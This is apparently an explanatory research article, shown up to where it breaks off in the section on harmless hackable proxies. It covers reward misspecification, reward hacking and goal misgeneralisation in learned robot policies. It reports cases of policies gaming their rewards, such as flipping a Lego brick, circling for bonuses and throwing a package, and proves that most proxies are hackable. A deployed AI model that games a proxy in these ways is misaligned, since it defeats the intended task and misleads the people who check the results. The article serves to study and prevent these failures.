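# Why learned robot policies may pursue the wrong objective: reward misspecification, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

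## How a robot policy gets its objective, and three ways it can be the wrong one

A robot policy is the function that turns a robot's observations into actions. In current research it is usually a neural network whose behaviour is learned in training rather than programmed by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to fit a signal, either a numerical score or a set of demonstrations to copy, which stands in for the task the designers have in mind. If the signal represents the task poorly, or if the network learns something other than the task from a good signal, the robot can become skilled at the wrong thing. AI safety researchers distinguish three such failures: reward misspecification, reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. The distinction matters in practice because correcting the reward removes the opportunity for reward hacking but can leave goal misgeneralisation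 unchanged.

One task can illustrate all three problems. A robot arm in front of a cabinet receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on this task in simulation and then ran them on a physical arm.

### What a policy is

At each step, the policy receives an observation o (camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings) and assigns probabilities to possible next actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write this as π(A | o), where A is a "chunk" of several consecutive actions. The robot executes the chunk, the policy receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the attempt ends. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

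Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts as a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to output robot actions. The term dates from RT-2, a July 2023 model, and most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters. Starting from web data helps because it contains far more drawers, handles and uses of the word "middle" than any robot dataset. But the network also has to learn which drawer the word refers to, and it may learn this badly. Some learned policies are not VLAs. Luo and colleagues, for example, used a network of about 250 million parameters that they trained for the task at hand.

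### Training by reward and training by demonstration

In reinforcement learning the signal is a number. The usual formal setting, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set it out, is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for the example, the positions of the arm and the drawers), a set of actions, probabilities for the starting state and for each next state, and a reward function that attaches a number r to every step. The return of a rollout is the sum of those numbers, with later ones discounted:

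G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward generally counts for less the later it comes. The value of a policy is its expected return, J(π) = E[G], the average over the rollouts it would produce. Training searches for a policy with a high value.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 at the step when the middle drawer comes open, which ends the rollout, and 0 at every other step. With γ = 0.99, a rollout that succeeds at step 50 has a return of about 0.61, and one that succeeds at step 100 has about 0.37. A slow policy that always succeeds at step 100 has a value of 0.37, while a hasty policy that succeeds at step 50 in half its rollouts and fails in the rest has a value of 0.30. With γ = 0.98, the order reverses, and the slow policy has a value of 0.13 and the hasty one 0.18. In this example, the discount factor determines whether training favours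 speed or reliability.

To search for better parameters, the robot, or more often a simulated copy, makes a batch of attempts. The algorithm scores them and adjusts the parameters to make the actions in higher-scoring attempts more probable, and then the next batch begins. Luo and colleagues ran 40 batches of 126 attempts in each of their main training runs. After training, the reward is usually no longer used. The deployed robot carries only the network, with whatever regularities training has left in it.

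Imitation learning replaces the score with examples. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a person operates the robot by remote control, and the system stores each observation with the action the person chose. Training then maximises the average of log π(A | o) over the stored pairs, which means the network should give high probability to what the person did. *RL²-VLA* (2026) sets this objective beside the reinforcement-learning one. The method is appealing in practice, according to *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, because nobody has to design a reward and the robot does less risky exploring. However, a demonstration is an incomplete record. For example, it shows that the operator pulled the middle drawer, but not which feature of the scene that choice depended on.

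The two methods combine easily, and *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) already described imitation followed by reinforcement learning as common. VLAs still rely mostly on imitation. Kadam and Parsa call supervised fine-tuning on the target robot the default, and *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes most VLA policies as mainly products of imitation. But the use of reward-based tuning after imitation is growing quickly. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a VLA that first learns from demonstrations and then improves using its own attempts and human corrections. Its developers applied the method to laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. Kadam and Parsa report that it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest of these tasks. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) also starts with imitation and then adds reinforcement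 learning, with a reward based only on success or failure in a simulator. Its gains carried over only slightly to a benchmark of moving objects that was not used in the reward stage, where success rose from 25.7% to 26.6%.

A policy with this history has drawn its behaviour from two signals, and either can mislead it.

### Three places where the objective can go wrong

The true reward is the score that would measure what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training uses. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) explains that designers use a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise. A simulator tracks the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could count a rollout as a success when the middle drawer opened by at least 54 millimetres. Even that is not quite the true reward, since a robot can open the middle drawer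 and pull another one open on the way. A physical cabinet normally has no sensor for drawer position. The designers may then use a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour, in this case from camera frames and the text of the instruction.

*The reward.* Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true reward. The mismatch is in the reward itself, so it exists before any policy has trained on it. For example, a reward model's score may depend on whether a drawer slides open but very little on which drawer it is. Luo and colleagues show that a reward model called Robometer scored a rollout that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. Hand-written rewards can also be misspecified, and so can constraints, the limits a policy must respect while it collects reward, such as a maximum contact force.

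*The optimisation.* Training then optimises the policy against that score. If the upper drawer is easier to reach, attempts that open it score highly early and often, and the algorithm makes them more probable. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that does badly on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues made this precise by asking whether two rewards can ever rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

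Suppose instead that the designers did fit a sensor to the middle drawer, so that the robot earned reward only for opening that drawer. Suppose also that in every training cabinet, only the middle drawer had a steel handle. A policy that opens the drawer with the steel handle would have earned full reward throughout training. In a new kitchen where the steel handle is on the bottom drawer, the robot opens that drawer without difficulty. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions, although the training signal was correct. The change from the training cabinets to the new kitchen is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy was trained in and those it is used in.

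That last definition covers only competent behaviour. If the gripper had closed on air beside the handle, the failure would have been one of capability in new conditions, with no sign of a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction because incompetence risks accidents, whereas a system that keeps its skills can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad states. The difference matters little with a drawer, but it would matter more for a robot that handles medicines.

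Reward hacking requires a misspecified reward, because if the proxy ranked every behaviour just as the true reward does, no policy could gain on the proxy by losing on the true reward. But a misspecified reward may do no damage. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards for simulated traffic, an epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, and found that training led to low true reward in five of them. None of these environments involved a robot arm, so the count shows only that both outcomes occur. Goal misgeneralisation can occur without any fault in the reward, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can also have an imperfectly specified goal and then generalise badly from it. For example, a robot could train on a camera score that accepts any drawer, and also learn to go for steel handles and keep doing so in the next kitchen.

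A policy that has learned only from demonstrations has no reward to hack. Goal misgeneralisation is still possible, because *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition that applies to any learning system selected by a scoring function, including one scored on its agreement with a human operator.

### Goodhart's law

Optimisation can turn a slight mismatch between the reward and the intended goal into a serious one. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The better-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a robotic example. A cleaning robot's use of bleach may ordinarily be proportional to how much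 it cleans, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the problem as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal (not the return) and ξ is the error. Suppose we rank a very large number of drawer rollouts by M and keep the top few. A rollout can reach the top because it is good or because a large error inflates its score. When the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are so rare that Goodhart's law appears only in a very weak form. With a heavier-tailed distribution, extreme errors are common enough to fill the top of the ranking, and maximising M can harm the goal. A learned reward model that is right about nearly every rollout can therefore still be a dangerous target if its few mistakes are large and training can find them.

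### Where the terms come from

Amodei and colleagues brought "reward hacking" into wide use in 2016, with a fictional office-cleaning robot as their running example. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. They sorted accidents by where in the design process something had gone wrong. This anticipated the later distinction, because it placed reward hacking under a wrong objective and distributional shift under a correct objective with faulty learning. In the 2016 paper, reward hacking is a fault of the objective function, which allows an easy solution that the designer did not intend. Later authors mostly use the phrase for the behaviour that exploits the fault and call the fault itself misspecification.

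Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected around 60 cases in *Specification gaming* (2020) and used the title as a broader term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They attributed the problem to the description of the task, not the learning algorithm, and warned that a better algorithm is more likely to find a loophole. They also counted the choice of training environment as part of the specification. By that definition, a task is badly specified if only the middle drawers of the training cabinets have steel handles, which makes specification gaming harder to distinguish from goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking only whether the feedback during training was correct.

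"Goal misgeneralisation" is the newest of the three terms. Langosco and colleagues first called the phenomenon an "objective robustness failure", then adopted Shah and colleagues' term in a later version of their paper. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines all three failures informally in a sentence each, much as above. Some authors use "goal misspecification" or "outer alignment failure" for reward misspecification.

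### What it means to say that a policy pursues an objective

All of these definitions use the word "goal". Shah and colleagues base their use of it on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for explaining a system's behaviour as if it had aims. A policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view the policy as performing that task well there. Under this definition, the network need not represent the goal, let alone desire it.

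Several goals may therefore fit the same behaviour. "Open the middle drawer", "open the drawer with the steel handle" and "open the drawer at the height of the gripper" all describe the trained robot equally well until it faces a cabinet where they refer to different drawers. Ngo and colleagues treat internally represented goals separately. They use the phrase only for policies that consistently select behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, and they said that how far policies without an explicit planning component do this is an important open question. The three failures can be defined and tested for without an answer to that question. A robot that opens the steel-handled drawer in one cabinet after another fits the behavioural description of pursuing steel-handled drawers, whether or not anything in its network amounts to a plan.

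## Hand-written rewards that leave out part of the task

The most direct way to give a robot a reward is to write it as code. At each step the code reads some quantities from the simulator or the sensors, such as the distance from the gripper to a handle, and turns them into one number. Often the number is a weighted sum,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

in which each f measures something about the step and each weight w sets how much that measurement counts. Such a reward can differ from the task because the designer left out a measurement that matters, or chose bad weights. It can also differ because some terms pay for behaviour that usually leads to the result, rather than for the result itself.

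### Missing terms and wrong weights

If a reward leaves out a quantity, the policy is not penalised for making it worse. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but ignores the passenger. A car trained on it may accelerate and brake violently, because discomfort does not lower the reward. A fuller driving reward would also account for collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the effects on people outside it. Reward terms can also overlap, as when the same dent is penalised once as a collision and again as a repair cost.

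Weights are harder to check by eye. Suppose a car earns up to 100 points for a trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and loses C points if it crashes. Staying parked earns 0. A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 50 − C, so with C = 20 it earns 30, and the reward ranks crashing above staying parked. Any C above 50 puts those two in the right order. But the weight also determines how much risk is acceptable. If a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest crash halfway, driving and staying parked are worth the same when

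100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) = 0.

With C = 150 this gives p = 0.5, so the reward favours driving as long as more than half the trips end safely. C has to be about a million to put the break-even point at one crash per 10,000 successful trips.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied 10 closely, nine of which gave enough detail to apply both tests. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to a car that never leaves its parking space. On the risk test, even the strictest reward would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These figures leave out discounting, which nearly all of the papers used in training, and one of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply, but the gap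 is too large for either point to explain much of it.

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty would stop the car from learning. Most attempts early in training end in a crash, so a penalty of a million points may train the policy not to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but treat it as a problem for the training method. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

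### Bonuses for progress

The third source of error exists because the most accurate rewards are often the hardest to learn from. A reward of 1 for an open drawer and 0 for everything else may describe the task well, but a robot that moves at random will almost never open the drawer. Until it does, every attempt scores 0 and the algorithm has no basis for ranking them. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. The policy then trains on R + F, where R is the original reward and F is the added reward.

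The bonus can easily change which policy is best. Suppose a gripper starts three steps from a drawer handle, and each action moves it one step closer or one step away. At the handle it can also pull, which opens the drawer, earns 10 and ends the rollout. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step closer and sets no penalty for a step away. Once at the handle, the robot can pull and collect 10. It can also back away for nothing, return for 1, and repeat. With γ = 0.99, doing that forever is worth

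0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7.

The best policy under this reward never opens the drawer. With γ = 0.9, the same sum is only about 4.7, so the best policy pulls the handle at once. Whether the bonus keeps the robot from opening the drawer therefore depends on γ, a training setting unrelated to the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), rewarded a learning system for driving a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the boat earned a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

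Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the drawer example, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the handle, and 0 once the rollout has ended. Moving from one step away to the handle now gives 0.99 × 0 − (−1) = 1, and backing away gives 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. If a robot at the handle backs away and returns, it gets −0.99 and then, one step later, a reward of 1 that is discounted to 0.99, so the total is zero.

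The same cancellation happens over any rollout. Discounted and written out, the bonuses are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and since the potential is 0 at the end, the total is −Φ(s₀). That depends on where the rollout started and not on anything the policy did. Every policy receives the same total, so their ranking does not change. In the example the total is always 3:

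| Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | No bonus | Bonus for approaching only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the handle and opens the drawer | 9.70 | 12.67 | 12.70 |
| Goes to the handle, then back and forth forever | 0 | 51.24 | 3.00 |

If a time limit stops the rollout while the gripper is in mid-air, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains unless the code sets the final potential to 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant, can make a worse policy come out best unless one assumes more about the task. The approach-only bonus is such a change. It leaves the best policy the same in some tasks, such as the drawer task with γ = 0.9, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

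The bonus can speed up learning even though it adds the same amount for every policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) explains how this works for algorithms that keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from taking each action in each state. A learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The potential therefore works as a first guess about which states are promising, and experience gradually corrects it. A bad guess can still make learning very slow. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit depends on the initial Q-values and the size of the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase this benefit.

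The guarantee also covers only the bonus. If R itself omits passenger comfort, potential-based shaping preserves the omission.

### The Lego brick

A designer can also set the reward at each step to Φ itself, instead of to the improvement in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this direct reward shaping. With this reward, the robot keeps receiving reward for as long as it stays in a promising state. The best-known case of a misspecified reward for a robot arm comes from a study that used this kind of reward.

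Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, training on the full task made no progress. They then added rewards of 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for holding it at least 3 centimetres above the table. With these rewards, the arm learned to grasp the brick but went no further. It learned the whole task only when the reward also included terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place on top of the other.

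Before arriving at that reward, Popov and colleagues tried several versions that went wrong. In one, the arm flipped the brick over instead of picking it up, which they attributed to a grasping reward that used "the wrong reference point on the brick". According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick puts that face on top, raising it by the height of the brick without any lifting. The designers meant the height as a sign that the arm had lifted the brick, and it would have been a good one if the brick had stayed upright. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller description of a successful stack would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Either condition is easy to forget, because a person picturing the task is unlikely to imagine the brick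 upside down.

In another version, the arm picked up the brick but never stacked it, because it kept receiving reward for as long as it held the brick. Stacking required letting go, which ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A potential-based bonus would have rewarded the arm once, when it grasped the brick, and given it nothing more for holding on.

Popov and colleagues describe these failures in one sentence and a video, and do not report how often each occurred. They caught the errors in simulation during development, and the trained policies later stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. The flip is therefore good evidence that one wrong reference point can redirect a whole policy, but it gives little indication of how many such errors a designer who watches the robot would miss.

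In the same study, Popov and colleagues found a way to avoid shaping. They had an already trained controller carry out part of the task and let the learning policy take over from there, so some rollouts began close to success. With these starting states, the plain reward of 1 for stacked bricks was enough, and the policy learned the task within a million steps in every training run. The method needs a controller or human demonstrator already able to do the task.

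### How experts write rewards

Popov and colleagues were unusual in reporting their failed rewards. Knox and colleagues wrote to the teams behind the driving papers to ask how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, and changed the terms or the weights until the driving looked satisfactory.

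Shaping was just as common, and Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. These papers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane or steering straight, or penalised it for changing lanes. These behaviours usually accompany good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. The reviewers studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the terms preserved the best policy. In the racing-game paper, the researchers did notice that their car failed to take the best line through the track partly because the reward kept it in the centre.

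Designing rewards by trial and error may remove the most obvious loopholes. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular ones in the driving rewards, and they suspect that designers had seen any such behaviour and removed its cause. They also consider it legitimate to tune shaping terms that are separate from the true reward, or to revise the true reward when a robot's behaviour shows the designer that the task was badly described. But they worry that trial and error fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Designers usually train longer once they have settled on a reward, and other people may then reuse it with other methods. The approach-only bonus for the drawer could fail in this way. An engineer who tested it with γ = 0.9 would see the drawer open every time and publish the reward, but a colleague who trained with γ = 0.99 would get a robot that waves its gripper in front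 of the handle.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of overfitting by observing experts in a controlled study that imitated the usual working conditions of reward design. They found that the experts did overfit their rewards. The experts also tended to judge each state and action separately by how good it was compared with the others. This leads to errors even without overfitting, because reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards over the whole rollout. The approach-only bonus looks sensible at any single step, since moving towards the handle is better than moving away, and the mistake appears only when the steps are added together. Booth and colleagues explain that designers take this risk because the reward that matches the task exactly is often too sparse to learn from.

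It helps to compare whole rollouts instead. Knox and colleagues recommend picking two rollouts, such as the crash and the parked car, where any reasonable person would agree which is better, and checking that the reward ranks them the same way. This takes a few minutes and needs no training run. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the idea into a metric that compares a person's preferences over sets of rollouts with the reward's ranking. The metric can mislead a designer if the person's answers do not reflect what they really want.

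### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. The standard example is Eureka, a system from 2023, which *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes. A language model reads the task instruction and the simulator's code and writes several candidate rewards. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the best. The model then revises the reward using summary statistics, such as the average, lowest and highest value of each term during training, without looking at what the robot did. Very different failures can produce similar statistics, and the model gets no sign that anything needs fixing when a policy reaches the goal in the wrong way.

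The Reward Design Agent, built by Lee and colleagues, uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to split the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, the model examines images from the rollouts and scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done. It then describes what went wrong and rewrites the reward to correct it. For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same model and the same amount of training.

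They tested both systems in simulation, on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid robot. Success means that the benchmark's own test counted the task as complete. Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, judged alignment, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction. It rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to a score between 0 and 1.

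| Who wrote the reward | Tabletop: success | Tabletop: alignment | Humanoid: success | Humanoid: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| People, with shaping terms | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| People, success only | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On the humanoid tasks, Eureka's rewards produced more success but less of the behaviour the instruction asked for. The clearest case is a task where the humanoid should walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Eureka's policies succeeded in 95% of attempts, but their alignment was only 0.29. In the example Lee and colleagues illustrate, the humanoid threw the package to the target. The benchmark counted this as a delivery because it checked only where the package ended up.

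The Reward Design Agent made a similar mistake at first. Its early reward produced a humanoid that leaned its torso on the box and shoved. The box arrived, but the instruction also called for placing both hands on it, and that subtask was only half met. The reward was a weighted sum, and the points for moving the box forward outweighed the missing points for hand contact. In its revision, the system multiplied the forward-motion term by the contact score of whichever hand was touching the box less. If either hand was off the box, that score was zero and the humanoid earned nothing for moving the box forward. Over the rounds of revision, alignment on this task rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

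For the human-written rewards with shaping terms, the paper's figure gives 0.16 alignment and 0.05 success on the humanoid tasks, while its text gives 0.25 and 0.08. The table above uses the figure's values because they match the averages of the per-task values in the appendix. The policies may have failed to learn in the 10 million steps they had, so the low success rate does not show that the human-written rewards described the tasks badly.

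The judge, GPT-4.1, is a bigger concern because it gave the Reward Design Agent's policies a perfect alignment score of 1.00 on a basketball task at which none of them ever succeeded. GPT-4.1 was instructed to take completion of the goal into account, so the perfect score is hard to explain. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. Without basketball, the Reward Design Agent still scores higher than Eureka, with an average alignment of 0.60 against 0.46, but this comparison rests on three tasks and a judge that was probably wrong about the fourth.

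The method also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate reward needs its own training run. A complete search for one humanoid task took between 240 and 360 hours of GPU time. This makes the method practical in a simulator but close to impossible on a physical robot.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Better ways of writing rewards still leave mistakes that nobody has noticed. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the written reward is wrong somewhere. The robot treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, taking into account the environment the designer wrote it for.

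The paper's running example is a robot that has to cross a landscape to reach a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. The reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into it.

In the model, the reward of a rollout ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) records its features, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and w holds a weight for each feature. Write w* for the true weights, w̃ for the weights the designer wrote down and M̃ for the training environment. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

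P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count when a robot optimises w̃ in M̃, so w*·φ̃ is the true reward that the written reward obtains there. The number β represents how good the designer is at the job. With a high β, the model treats a written reward that does badly in training as very unlikely. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

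P(w*) is the prior, the robot's belief about the true weights before it sees the written reward. Z(w*) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Computing it exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

The training map contains no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever the robot does. The true weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero and has no effect on the exponential or on Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the written reward does not change the belief about lava. The training map does contain grass, and the written reward carries information about it. The method therefore distinguishes terrain the designer made a decision about from terrain that never came up in training.

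To let the robot act under this uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of possible weights from the distribution and have the robot plan for the worst of them at each step. If the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and 10, the robot plans as if lava were worth −10 and goes round it.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that follows the written reward literally can go to the lava if that reward happens to rely on the wrong sensor. With inverse reward design, the robot went to the target that both sensors identified. The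 method also worked when the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. However, every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had already sorted each square into dirt, grass or target.

The method has substantial limits, most of which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state. A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. The reward has to be a weighted sum of features, and the prior has to give some probability to a reward close to the true one. The inference repeatedly solves a planning problem, which is feasible on a small grid but takes a great deal of computation for an arm with many joints. The model also assumes that designers make simple, independent errors, so it does not account for systematic ones, such as the habit Booth and colleagues observed of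 judging single steps instead of sums.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the method to be most useful for asking the designer further questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) applies this idea to driving by proposing new test environments in which the current reward might fail. With a simulated designer and six different sets of initial environments, this recovered better rewards than picking environments at random or by how hard they looked. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

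## When raising the proxy reward lowers the true one

A reward can contain any of these mistakes and still train a good policy. The damage depends on which behaviours the robot can learn and whether the proxy ranks a worse one above a better one. Skalse and colleagues based the first formal definition of reward hacking on this comparison and proved that almost every proxy ranks some behaviours wrongly. Researchers use experiments to test whether training leads a policy to exploit these errors, and nearly all of those experiments have used simulators and games.

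### Comparing two policies

Fix an environment and a set of policies Π, and write J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the two rewards. The proxy is hackable if Π contains policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies Π if Π contains two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If Π contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable. Ties do not count as errors, so an unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ.

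Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Each room has a value, and the return is the total value of the rooms the robot cleans. The table lists the values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True values | Proxy values | Pair that the two rewards rank in opposite orders | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone (proxy 1, true 1) and bedroom with kitchen (proxy 0, true 2) | Yes |
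| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic with bedroom (proxy 2, true 2.5) and kitchen alone (proxy 1, true 3) | Yes |

If the owner cares equally about all the rooms, the designer can safely leave out the kitchen, but not both the kitchen and the bedroom. Treating the rooms as equal is safe when the kitchen is worth 2 but unsafe when it is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details as long as all of them together matter no more than any single thing it includes. To check this, the designer must already know the true values fairly well.

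### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

In the table, the robot either cleans a room or does not, but a learned policy usually assigns probabilities to its actions. This makes the proxy in the second row, which omits the kitchen, hackable. Suppose one robot cleans only the kitchen, every day, and a second cleans the whole house on one day in six, chosen at random, and otherwise does nothing. The first robot has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The second has a proxy return of 2/6 and a true return of 3/6, or 0.5. Switching from the first robot to the second therefore raises the proxy return but halves the true one.

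Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. They proved that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and an equivalent one ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

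The proof is short if a policy may choose at random, at the start of a rollout, which of two behaviours to follow throughout. Suppose that neither reward is trivial and that the proxy is unhackable. Then some policy is best under both rewards, and some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. As λ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from their lowest value to their highest. So for any policy π, exactly one mixture π_α has the same proxy return as π, and exactly one mixture π_β has the same true return. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the proxy is unhackable. So α always equals β, which means the two rewards rank policies in the same order and are equivalent. For the kitchen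 robot, α is 0 and β is 1/3, so the halfway point is 1/6, the one day in six used earlier.

Most learned policies randomise independently at each step, so they cannot mix behaviours in this way. The general proof relies on return being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. If these discounted frequencies are the coordinates of a space, each policy is a point in it, and each reward has a single direction of increase across the whole space. Unless the two rewards share the same direction, there is always some step that raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The argument works wherever a policy can change slightly in every direction, so the problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that almost always pick the same action in a given state.

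If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into a reward that reverses the order of some pair of policies. A pair must tie before it reverses, so at the first new tie the reward has stopped distinguishing between two policies but has not put any pair in the wrong order. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set, which is why two of the cleaning proxies could be unhackable. But the theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the one a designer chooses may still be hackable.

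### Hackable proxies that do no harm

The fourth proxy in the table is hackable, yet a robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms, which is what the owner wants. The error matters only if something keeps the robot from cleaning all three. Suppose the battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen or both the attic and the bedroom. The robot then cleans the attic and bedroom, and the true reward is 2.5 instead of 3.

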